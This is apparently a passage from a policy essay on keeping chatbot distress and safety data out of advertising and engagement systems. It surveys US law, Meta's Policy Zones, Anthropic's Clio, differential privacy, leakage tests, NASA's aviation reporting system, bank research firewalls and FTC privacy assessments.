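American rules on safety data and children's data mostly restrict selling the data or using it for advertising. The FTC's order against Facebook, for example, restricts the use of security phone numbers for ads, and its order against Avast bans the sale of browsing data for advertising. Neither restriction would stop a company from using a distress score to time notifications to its own users.

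COPPA, the US children's privacy law, lets services use persistent identifiers, such as cookie IDs, without parental consent to support their internal operations, which include both security and personalizing content. In 2024, the FTC proposed to stop companies from relying on this exception to prompt children to use a service more, for example with push notifications, but it left that restriction out of the amendments it finalized in January 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). They now have to explain which internal operations they use the identifiers for, but parents still don't get a specific veto over engagement prompts.

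The companion chatbot laws that New York and California passed in 2025 have a similar gap. Both require operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 also requires annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027, without personal information about users. These requirements give operators a good reason to detect distress, but neither law specifically prohibits them from reusing the resulting flags to increase engagement.

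Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, is more protective. It generally bans selling users' identifiable health information or what they type. It also bans using what they type to decide which ads to show them, except for ads for the chatbot itself. A company in Utah therefore couldn't use Maya's message to advertise a sleeping aid, but the advertising ban wouldn't stop it from using the message to promote more conversations with its chatbot.

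A ban on all reuse for "service improvement" would also stop companies from using flagged chats to fix a model that gives dangerous advice, which is a reasonable argument for leaving them some freedom. Lawmakers could avoid this by copying the approach to age checks and listing the permitted uses of crisis flags, such as offering help, testing the model's answers and withholding ads. Companies would then need explicit consent for anything else.

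The GDPR probably already prohibits the 11 p.m. notification, so Europe's gap is mostly in enforcement. Maya would see only a friendly message on her phone, with no sign that a distress score had determined its timing. To prove a violation, a regulator would need access to the company's experiments or to the code that set the time.

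## Technical barriers between safety data and optimization

A regulator who could inspect the code behind Maya's 11 p.m. notification would still need a precise rule to check it against. A good candidate is that two users who differ only in a safety label should get the same results from the systems that choose ads, rank content and time notifications:

P(output | other data, label = 1) = P(output | other data, label = 0)

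The left side is the probability of some output, such as a notification at 11 p.m., for a user with the label "possible distress", given all the other data the system has on that user. The right side is the probability of the same output for an otherwise identical user without the label. The rule uses probabilities because these systems are partly random, for instance when they assign people to A/B tests.

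A gap between group averages doesn't necessarily break the equality. Suppose a provider sends late notifications to half of the users who often chat at night and to no one else. If 60% of flagged users and 20% of other users often chat at night, then 30% of flagged users and 10% of the others get late notifications, even though the software never read the label.

The equality keeps the safety team's label out of commercial systems, but those systems can still detect distress from the chat itself, which is arguably a flaw in the rule. To prevent this, a provider would also have to restrict those systems' use of prompts and usage data.

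Protective uses break the equality on purpose, since the whole point of a distress label is to treat some people differently. A provider could list the exceptions like this:

| Output | May it depend on the distress label? |
| --- | --- |
| Helpline card | Yes |
| More careful answers from the chatbot | Yes |
| Whether an ad appears beside the current chat | Yes, but only to remove it |
| Which ad appears in a later chat | No |
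| Time of a notification | No |
| Order of suggested topics | No |

The exception for ads should allow the label to reduce ads but never to increase them. If free users normally see an ad in 40% of chats, the label may lower that rate to zero for Maya's current chat. In her next ordinary chat, the 40% rate applies again.

### Separate stores and purpose checks

In the hypothetical provider's log, the distress score sat in the same row as the account ID and a field showing whether the person came back within 24 hours. The simplest barrier is to move the score to a separate safety database, under a random identifier that appears nowhere else except in a table linking it to Maya's account. Only the safety service can read that table.

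An analyst might still get around this. If both databases record the exact second of each message, the analyst can match them by time, much as a shop could have found its customers in Avast's browsing records. The ordinary event log may also record that the app showed Maya a helpline card, which reveals the label even without a score. To prevent both, the provider would have to round or drop the times and move the card events to the safety database.

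With purpose-based access control, anyone who requests data must state a purpose as well as prove who they are. An analyst who works for both the safety and growth teams could read the scores to review missed crises but not to study retention. But this check happens only when someone opens the table. If the analyst copies weekly averages into a dashboard for managers, the dashboard has its own access list, and the purpose restriction no longer applies.

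Meta had this problem on a much larger scale. In an engineering post, Meta (2024) said it had relied on "point checking", meaning if-statements in code and access lists on datasets. Engineers had to audit these checks often as the code changed, and access lists worked only if engineers kept data for different purposes in physically separate datasets. This approach did not scale when Meta had to enforce restrictions across dozens of systems.

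### How Policy Zones works

Meta replaced many of these checks with Policy Zones, part of its Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Policy Zones is a form of information flow control, which tracks tagged data through a system and blocks flows that the tags forbid. Engineers attach a purpose tag to a dataset, and anything computed from that dataset must have restrictions at least as strict.

Meta's 2024 post illustrates Policy Zones with an imaginary rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. When a request loads banana data, engineers tag the request, which creates a "banana zone" around it. If code in the zone writes to an untagged log, the software flags a violation. The engineers can tag the log, cut off the flow, or establish that no banana data reaches the log. The software only records violations until engineers have resolved them all, and then it blocks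 new ones.

Meta (2025) gives an example from its data warehouse, where it analyzes data in bulk. Meta collects delivery times and other details about messages, though not their content, and tags them MESSAGING_DATA. When an engineer submits a database query, one program works out which tables the query reads and writes. A second program compares the tables' tags with each other and with the job's purpose. If the tags permit the flow, it issues a signed token, which the warehouse checks before releasing any data.

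The hypothetical provider could tag its scores DISTRESS_DATA and permit their use for three purposes: crisis help, testing the model's answers and withholding ads. A job that averaged the scores by week could then run only if its output table had the same tag. If the growth team's notification software tried to read that table, the system would block it, even if nobody on the team knew where the averages came from. This would have stopped use of the scores from gradually expanding from the helpline card to the dashboard and then to growth analysis.

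Models trained on tagged data can also carry its tags. Meta trains spam filters on messaging details, and these models get the MESSAGING_DATA tag too. A chatbot provider could similarly tag any model trained on distress scores and stop its ad software from loading it.

Meta says Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyzes tens of millions of data flows a day, and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour. Meta took years to build the software into its main systems, and a single complicated restriction could require work from hundreds or thousands of engineers. A small chatbot company could hardly afford that, but it would have far fewer systems to cover.

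*Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists "label creep" among the design challenges. If a job reads one tagged column for a trivial reason, everything computed from its output may inherit the tag, making ordinary work impossible. Meta therefore lets engineers remove a tag when the output no longer contains anything sensitive, for example after an expert has reviewed it. Each removal could be a mistake. A reviewer might reasonably decide that a table of average distress by hour of the day is harmless, and the growth team could then use it to choose when to send notifications.

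Policy Zones can follow data through database queries fairly easily, but data flows in general-purpose code are harder to trace, and Meta has gone back to separate data stores for some jobs that use such code. The company has been fairly open about these problems, and Marsala (2025), also of Meta, gave a conference talk on early designs that did not work. Still, all the figures come from Meta, and there seems to be no published outside test of whether the software blocks what it should.

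Even a perfect system of this kind enforces only the purposes the company writes down. Meta uses its messaging details to detect abuse and to improve product performance. If the hypothetical provider listed "product improvement" as a permitted use of distress scores, the software would let the growth team read them and would report no violation.

### Deleting scores sooner

Deleting scores quickly limits what anyone can do with them later, including a company that buys the provider out of bankruptcy. If the provider deletes Maya's score after 30 days, nobody can build a year-long record of her moods. But the 11 p.m. notification uses a score from the previous day, so a 30-day limit doesn't affect it. To prevent that use through deletion alone, the provider would have to discard the score within hours. Reviewers then couldn't reconstruct a crisis afterwards or notice that it was Maya's third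 that month.

Deletion can also take a long time because companies keep copies in caches, backups and several data centers. In 2019, Shastri and colleagues reported that Google Cloud's deletion process could take up to 180 days. A provider that started such a process on day 30 might still have a copy of Maya's score on day 210.

### Reporting on groups instead of people

Many teams don't need individual records at all. A researcher who wants to know what people use a chatbot for needs only totals and general descriptions. Anthropic built a system called Clio to produce these for its chatbot Claude. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

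1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, such as what the user asked for, without names or other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. It discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
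5. Another check removes any group whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimum group sizes. They also keep the number of groups secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Clio costs only about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, Clio placed 94% under the right one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a similar set of chats about harmful topics. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an AI model judged that about 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The judging model had scored 98% on a separate set of examples.

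Anthropic uses one version of Clio for research and product analysis and another for safety. In the safety version, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check so that it can find and ban people who break its rules. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorized staff may see the results, which can be linked to individual accounts. Clio helped the company catch a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules on its own. A version that showed only groups could have revealed the pattern but not which accounts to remove.

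Grouping conversations protects individuals much better than it keeps safety labels out of product decisions. Clio's map of conversations can color each group by its growth rate or its safety classifier scores. Tamkin and colleagues used those scores to find that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with résumés and chats about Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But a product team with a similar map could notice that late-night chats about loneliness score high for distress and are growing fast, and design features to encourage them. Nothing in the paper suggests that Anthropic has done this.

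Three outside research groups have since used the group version, now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team when they show violations of its rules. Sending research data to a safety team is less worrying than the reverse.

Leaving small groups out of a report doesn't always hide their size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a hypothetical report on 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the third category because it is too small, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person or a small group.

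*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio to show that all of Clio's layers of protection can fail together and expose a targeted person's illness. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on AI models following instructions to leave out personal details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these instructions may not work as well with future models and proposes a mathematical guarantee instead.

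Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the results of an analysis. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails.

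Suppose the provider reports how many students at Maya's college it flagged this week. The true count is 40 with Maya and 39 without her. The provider adds random noise to the count before publishing it. The noise is zero with probability 1/3, and each further step up or down is half as likely, so +1 and −1 each have probability 1/6. A published count of 40 then has probability 1/3 if Maya is in the data and 1/6 if she isn't. No result is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69, and δ is zero.

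Even someone who knew about the other 39 students and thought there was a 50% chance that the provider had flagged Maya could be at most 67% sure after seeing the report. The noise changes the count by 1.3 on average, which would hardly matter if the true count were in the thousands.

The protection weakens with each new report, because the ε values add up. If the provider publishes ten weekly counts with fresh noise and Maya is either in all of them or in none, the limit on the ratio rises from 2 to 2^10, or 1,024, which gives her hardly any protection. A provider therefore has to limit the total ε across all its reports, not just the ε of each one.

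Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to do a similar job to Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It uses a differentially private method to group conversations, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the group's description receives only the top keywords, not the chats. A few keywords can't convey much of what people said. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses the same crisis in 50 chats gets much less protection than someone who mentions it once.

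Differential privacy would not stop a growth team from timing notifications to reach distressed users, whatever the value of ε. It hides whether a particular user is in the data, but the team could still learn that distressed users tend to come back at 11 p.m. The team could use that pattern only if its software could also identify which users are distressed, so the provider would still need to restrict access to individual labels.

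### Processing that staff cannot inspect

The provider could run its distress classifier on Maya's phone, or in protected hardware on a server, so that no employee can see the chat or the score. The classifier would trigger a helpline card in the app and then discard the score.

Staff would then find it harder to correct mistakes. If the classifier missed a crisis, nobody could read the chat to find out why unless the user shared it. Hiding data from staff doesn't hide it from other software. An ad auction could run inside the same protected hardware and use the distress score to set prices. To satisfy the equality, the provider must also limit what leaves the protected environment, for instance to a single instruction to show the card.

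Christakis combines this kind of protection with several others in his proposal for a Sealed Mode. Users would see a clearly labeled option such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". It would exclude training and ads, prevent information from these chats from being used for personalization elsewhere, minimize human review, and strictly limit data retention. It would also use cryptography, so users could rely on technical constraints and not only on the provider's promises. He doesn't prescribe a specific design.

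Sealed Mode would help people who know in advance that they want to discuss something private. Maya, late on a bad night, would probably start typing in the ordinary chat. Choosing the mode could also reveal something about her. If the app logs that she opened a health option at 11:40 p.m., the ad system might use that event even though it can't read the chat. The provider would therefore have to protect the record of who uses the mode as carefully as it protects the conversations.

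His separate controls for safety, analytics and training in ordinary chats would let Maya refuse analytics without refusing crisis help. He also thinks users should be able to keep their chat history without agreeing to training, and that a thumbs-down should never cancel an opt-out. Where feasible, he would have providers notify users when escalating a conversation for review, or give them a log of the kinds of access.

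Separate settings would also make purpose tags more useful. If Maya refused analytics, the provider could attach that choice to her data and block analytics jobs from reading it. Meta's consent checks already work similarly.

### How the label's influence gets through

A trained model can retain what it learned from a label after the label is deleted. Suppose an engineer trains the notification system on distress scores for a month before a reviewer notices and deletes the scores. By then, the model has learned that people who write short messages after midnight and mention exams often respond to a late notification. It will keep sending late notifications to people like Maya without using the scores.

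The model would now pass the equality test because the label is no longer one of its inputs. The provider therefore has to apply the rule to training data as well as live data, and retrain the model without the scores. Even that may not be enough if the provider trains the model for return visits, since the experiments with simulated therapy chats showed that a model can learn to recognize vulnerable users from their conversations alone.

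Missing ads can reveal which users the provider has flagged. Suppose the provider flags 5% of free users on a given evening and shows them no ads, while for everyone else one chat in five has no ad because nothing suitable is available. After one chat without an ad, the probability that the user is flagged rises from 5% to 21%. After three in a row, it is 87%. An ad system that learns from records of which ads people saw recently could detect, without anyone looking for the pattern, that users with several ad-free chats behave differently, and start to treat them differently.

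The provider could disguise the pattern by giving a random 5% of its other users an ad-free evening. A user with three ad-free chats in a row would then have only a 48% chance of having been flagged, but the provider would lose about 5% of its remaining ad revenue. Keeping records of missing ads out of the ad system's training data would cost less, although staff might still need those records to investigate faults.

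A/B tests are harder to control because a label can affect their results without any data crossing a barrier. Suppose the provider tests two distress score thresholds for showing its helpline card, 0.80 and 0.90. The growth team can't see the scores, but it sees that slightly more people return with the higher threshold, perhaps because fewer of them saw the card and closed the app to call someone. The team therefore recommends 0.90, and fewer people in distress get help.

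Information flow control might have nothing to block here, because the software can calculate return rates from ordinary login records. The distress label affected the result by changing what people did. The provider could prevent this by not using return rates to decide experiments on safety features, but managers would have to enforce that rule.

### Tests for leakage

An outside researcher could look for leakage by opening two similar accounts, writing a distressed message in one and a neutral message in the other, and comparing the ads and notifications that follow. But the accounts would then differ in their text as well as their safety labels, so the researcher couldn't tell which caused a difference. Differences could also arise by chance, so the researcher would need about 3,800 accounts in each group to distinguish a 12% notification rate from a 10% rate with conventional statistical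 reliability.

The provider can run a much better version of this test internally. It can run the notification software twice on one user's record with the same random choices, changing only the distress label from 0 to 1 between runs. Any difference in the output breaks the equality unless it is on the list of protective exceptions. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a chatbot's distress labels.

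Testers can also plant artificial records and search for them in places they should never reach. The 2018 audit of Facebook ran a similar test on a live system with new phone numbers. The hypothetical provider could create accounts with ordinary chats and false distress scores of 0.95, then check whether any of those accounts appeared in a growth team's tables or on a notification list.

Mehta (2026) applied this method to group summaries in *CanaryBench*, using invented data rather than a deployed system. He generated 3,000 conversations, planted unique strings such as made-up email addresses in many of them, and sorted them all into groups. When the software quoted examples in its summaries, 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings leaked at least one. When Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier, none of the remaining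 32 groups leaked.

The test makes the defense look somewhat better than it is, because the filter also searched for strings shaped like the planted ones. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so the count would have missed a summary that described "a chemistry student in Ohio who failed an exam."

Human testers can look for clues like that. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from group descriptions that a deployed system had produced from real conversations for Anthropic's outside research partners. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit did not test whether safety labels influenced Anthropic's product decisions.

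A data-lineage audit can help answer that question. The auditor starts with the table of distress scores, finds every job that reads it, and then follows the jobs that read their output. Meta uses such maps on its live systems to find where data goes before it turns on enforcement, and it has automated checks for incorrect tags. Its engineering posts give no error rates. At the hypothetical provider, an audit could trace the scores from the safety database to the managers' dashboard and on to the weekly experiment report. The trace would end there if a growth analyst read the report and manually set notifications for 11 p.m.

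## Who should control oversight data

Software can't stop an analyst from acting on a report by hand, but a manager assigned to do so can. Technical barriers also depend on people, who decide which uses a purpose tag permits, approve exceptions, set the score at which a helpline card appears, and can switch off the blocking when it breaks something. If the head of growth holds those powers, the barriers will probably last only until they cost the company a lot of money.

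### A safety team that can refuse

The simplest arrangement is for the safety team to own the data, so that nobody else can use it without that team's written approval. Each approval should cover a single use, because permission for "product research" would soon cover everything. The team should also log its refusals. At the hypothetical provider, the log might look like this:

| Request | From | Decision | Reason given |
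| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test a new model's answers on flagged chats | Model team | Approved for 60 days | Could fix dangerous answers |
| Remove ads from flagged chats | Ads team | Approved, as a yes or no only | Protects users |
| Compare return rates above and below 0.80 | Growth team | Refused | Would show what keeps distressed users coming back |
| "Product health" study of the same return rates | Growth team | Refused, then approved by the chief executive | None |

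An auditor would learn most from the last row, where the growth team renamed a refused request and the chief executive overruled the safety team without giving a reason. A log that listed only approvals would make this look like an ordinary project. A log with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the growth team may have found the scores somewhere else and never asked. The auditor can check by comparing the log with a map of where the data goes.

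A head of safety who depends on the person requesting oversight data will find it hard to refuse, even with the right to do so. The head of safety should therefore report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on user numbers or ad sales, and growth managers should have no say in the safety team's pay or budget. The head of safety also needs direct access to the board, because every reporting line ends with a chief executive who has to care about revenue.

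Written approval would probably not have prevented Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris, a company started by the charity's founder and partly owned by the charity. The charity needed an approver with nothing to gain from Loris.

Meta's revenue limits show that a safety team can own every fraud score and still be unable to act on them if another department decides how much income enforcement may cost the company. The safety team therefore also needs control of the thresholds and enough budget to enforce them. A log of each enforcement action stopped by a revenue limit would also help, and could settle whether Meta's 0.15% figure was a hard limit, which Meta denies.

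Any company can adopt these measures within weeks and has little excuse not to. But it can reverse them just as quickly, as Meta did when it disbanded its team for Chinese scam ads.

### How NASA keeps pilots' reports from their regulator

Aviation has long had an agency other than the regulator collect safety reports. Pilots know the most about their own mistakes but have good reason not to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that can suspend their licenses. The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975 and soon decided that more people would report if another agency received the reports, so it chose NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

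Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), this is what happens when she reports it:

1. She describes the incident on a paper or online form. Her name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident.
3. If anything is unclear, NASA's staff can use the strip to contact her.
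4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
5. NASA deletes everything else that could identify her or anyone named in the report.
6. It sends urgent hazards to the FAA without names, and publishes its broader findings.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports. A federal regulation also prohibits the FAA from using them, or "information derived therefrom", in enforcement actions under its general flight rules. That wording is useful because it covers derived data. A similar rule for a chatbot company would cover a weekly average of distress scores as well as the scores themselves.

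The protection has exceptions. NASA refers crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and sends both to the FAA with the names still attached. The FAA can also punish a violation that it discovers in some other way, such as from radar. The pilot can then avoid a fine or license suspension by producing her stamped strip, provided she broke the rule inadvertently, sent the report within 10 days and had no violation on record from the previous five years. The FAA may still find that she broke the rule. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who have shown that they aren't competent to fly.

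The FAA ran its own version for about a year with little result, whereas NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976. This is good evidence that people will use the system, but weaker evidence of why they do. Trust in NASA must be part of the reason, but so is the waiver, which encourages pilots to report even minor slips as a kind of insurance. The total doesn't measure how many incidents go unreported.

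The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. But NASA isn't entirely independent of the FAA, which pays for the system and has a seat on its advisory committee. The arrangement seems to work because NASA returns the strips, so it would have no list of names to hand over if the FAA changed its mind about confidentiality.

### What a chatbot company could copy

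NASA can take days to process a report. A chatbot company has to show Maya a helpline card before she closes the app, so it needs to know which account is hers and can't send her distress score to an outside body and wait for a reply.

The company could separate the immediate response from later study. Its own safety service would use the score to show the card, then restrict access to the score. An outside custodian, such as a university or nonprofit, would receive a record of the incident without Maya's account details. The custodian would look for patterns across many incidents and warn the company about urgent faults. The company would need to define exceptions in advance, such as allowing its reviewers to identify a user who threatens to kill someone.

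Chats would be harder to anonymize than aviation safety reports. A pilot knows that strangers will read her report and can leave out private details, but Maya didn't expect anyone else to read what she told ChatGPT about failing chemistry. The custodian should therefore receive short incident summaries, or have its staff read chats inside the company's systems and take away only their findings.

Pilots also choose to report, and get some protection in return. Maya did not choose to be scored, and she gains nothing from secrecy between two departments. The pilot's closest counterpart may be an engineer who notices that the growth team is using distress labels. An outside body could take reports from such employees and conceal who sent them, although the sender of a detailed report would be hard to conceal on a team of six.

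The ban on other uses is the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't slow down the safety service. A law or contract could let the service act on a score immediately while prohibiting anyone from using the score, or anything computed from it, for ads or user retention.

### The barriers inside investment banks

Investment banks have tried to separate their research and banking departments while keeping both in-house. Research analysts tell investors which shares to buy, while bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. A "sell" recommendation can offend a company that pays the bank millions.

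In the late 1990s, bankers had far too much influence over securities analysts. Investigators found that some bankers evaluated analysts' performance and implicitly promised clients favorable research, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. Analysts' pay depended partly on how much they helped the bankers. At one point, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by 35 to 1.

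Twelve firms settled with regulators in 2003 and 2004 for more than $1.4 billion. They had to physically separate their research and banking departments and stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue or bankers' opinions. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies the analysts covered, and the two sides could communicate only in certain circumstances. The industry's own regulators introduced rules for all firms around the same time, but these were less strict in some respects.

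The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations fell to 3 to 1 by June 2003. The settlement can't explain most of the drop, because the first ten firms had signed it only in April. The technology bubble had already burst, and the new industry rules had begun in 2002.

A comparison between banks is more informative. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study that compared each analyst's recommendation with the median for the same stock to test whether analysts were more optimistic about their own bank's clients. At the 12 sanctioned banks, this bias fell by as much as 81% after the settlement. It remained strong at large banks that only had to follow the industry rules.

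The bias that lingered at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and by 2009 the bias had disappeared. Larocque attributes the improvement to the harsher consequences of getting caught, and suggests that the banks also changed their culture, hiring or training. The 12 banks faced both the penalties and the stricter terms, so it is difficult to separate the effect of punishment from that of rules, but weaker rules without a penalty weren't enough.

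Less bias didn't necessarily make the research better. The ten studies GAO reviewed had mixed results on whether analysts' forecasts became more accurate or their recommendations more profitable. Independent monitors found that the banks were generally complying, though some people told GAO that firms could get around certain restrictions.

The settlement's special terms have ended. In *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the SEC, the US securities regulator, announced on December 5 that it had agreed to end them, and a court has since approved. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. FINRA's own rules still bar bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and they also apply to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered.

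Arthur Levitt, a former head of the SEC, wanted to keep the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement banks broke the rules on seeking business in 2014 despite that requirement. Chaperones therefore didn't prevent every violation, but they may have prevented many. Larocque's data end in 2009 and FINRA's current rule dates from 2015, so her results can't settle the argument.

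A chatbot company could easily adopt the rules on pay. It could also copy the chaperones by having someone from its legal team attend and take notes whenever growth and safety staff discuss distress scores. Bias would be harder to measure than it was at banks, where researchers could compare analysts' recommendations. Outsiders can't see a chatbot company's distress thresholds or the experiments behind its notifications.

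### Zoë Hitzig's case against relying on promises

OpenAI has made fairly specific commitments about advertising, including that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't optimize for time spent. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left the company in February 2026, the month ad tests began, because she didn't trust it to keep such promises. ABC15 reported that she explained her decision in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

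The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports Hitzig's concern that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. She calls these conversations an "archive of human candor" and thinks an advertising business built on them could manipulate users, though she doesn't object to advertising as such. This is a fear about where commercial pressure will lead, not evidence that safety labels have been misused. But she identifies a real problem, because OpenAI can rewrite its own commitments.

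She made three proposals, which SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized. OpenAI could use profits from one group of customers to pay for another, for example by charging businesses enough to support free users. If that isn't possible, she wants real oversight of how the company uses people's data, "not a blog post of principles". Her last option is to give control of the data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

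Charging businesses more would weaken a provider's financial motive to reuse oversight data, although a provider with no ads might still want free users to return often so that some of them subscribe. Binding oversight would work even if the motive remained. According to The Decoder, she has in mind independent bodies with real power to decide how a company uses data.

Meta treats rulings by its independent Oversight Board on individual posts as binding and the board's broader policy recommendations as advice, so Gizmodo's objection that Meta has "routinely ignored and flouted" the board goes a little too far. The board's narrow role is the greater problem for Hitzig's proposal, because the board reviews decisions about content and has no authority over the fraud scores in Meta's ad auctions. A similar board for ChatGPT might rule that an ad should not have appeared beside a particular chat,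 without seeing how the system chose the ad. To be useful, it would need access to the code and experiments, the power to forbid a use of data, and funding that OpenAI couldn't withdraw.

A trust would have a stronger duty to users. If the growth team wanted to time notifications with distress scores, the trustees would have to decide whether this was good for people like Maya, and users might be able to sue trustees who ignored the question. The trustees couldn't approve every helpline card in time, but they could approve purposes in advance and require the company to build them into its purpose tags.

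Someone would still have to choose the trustees. The company would prefer people who rarely refuse its requests. If hundreds of millions of users elected the trustees, as in a cooperative, turnout would probably be tiny. The trustees would also depend on the company to tell them what its software does, so they would need someone to check that account.

### What outside assessors have found

The United States has tried outside checks for more than a decade. The FTC's privacy orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 required regular assessments by outside firms. FTC officials predicted that the assessments would show whether the companies kept their promises.

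The assessors did much less. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) examined the public versions of the assessments and found that both companies had chosen a type of review that relied on management's own assertions. Google's assessors checked seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy program and employees who worked on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier only confirms that the company jumped over it.

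In her example, an assessor checks that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak password and sees whether the system accepts it.

In its first report in 2013, Facebook's assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), noted that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking what phone makers and other device companies did with users' data. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook responded by changing the standard for later assessments. In 2017 PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then, as the privacy group EPIC (2018) pointed out, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users.

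The assessments also failed to stop Facebook from using security phone numbers for ads. Researchers exposed that practice in 2018 with a few SIM cards and no access to the company's systems. Gray criticizes the assessors for not mapping how personal data moved through the companies. Such a map could have shown them that phone numbers provided for login security were reaching the ad system.

The FTC's 2020 order against Facebook corrected several of these faults. The FTC has to approve the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and not rely mainly on management's assertions, according to the law firm Hunton. The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the board, and JD Supra notes that Facebook's managers can't attend those meetings.

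The consulting firm Protiviti delivered the first assessment under this order in 2021. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) reports that Facebook had created new procedures to keep security phone numbers out of ad targeting. Protiviti also found "gaps and weaknesses" that would take substantial work to fix, so it was evidently willing to criticize its client. But the public version redacts even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed. Readers can't tell whether Protiviti followed a phone number through Facebook's systems or only read the new procedures. Facebook said the FTC had decided on the redactions to protect confidential business information.

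In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Meta of violating the order. It proposed to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* warned that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The concern is reasonable, because an assessor who feared blame for a scandal might refuse almost everything.

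Meta called the accusation a "political stunt" and, in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. The objection has some merit, since a new program is bound to have gaps. But the dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported Meta's argument that a federal court had exclusive authority over the settlement. The better assessor had identified problems within about a year, but five years later the parties couldn't agree on who was entitled to act on them.

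Companies can also try to get rid of an order. In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel or change the 2022 order over Twitter's use of security details, arguing that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists" (MediaPost, *Musk To FTC*, 2026). Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, answers that a change of name shouldn't free the company from its obligations. Twelve states support X's request. The FTC will decide, and its members are no longer independent of the president after a Supreme Court ruling in June (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*). An assessor's influence could therefore depend on who wins the next election.

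In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case about children's safety brought by nearly every US state and territory. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who may take concerns directly to the attorneys general (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Gray had similarly recommended that assessors report directly to the FTC. The newer settlement doesn't rely on a single agency, but it is too early to know how well the auditor will work.

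Companies' own accounts of outside reviews deserve some suspicion. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, a jury found in September 2026 that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including in statements about an outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

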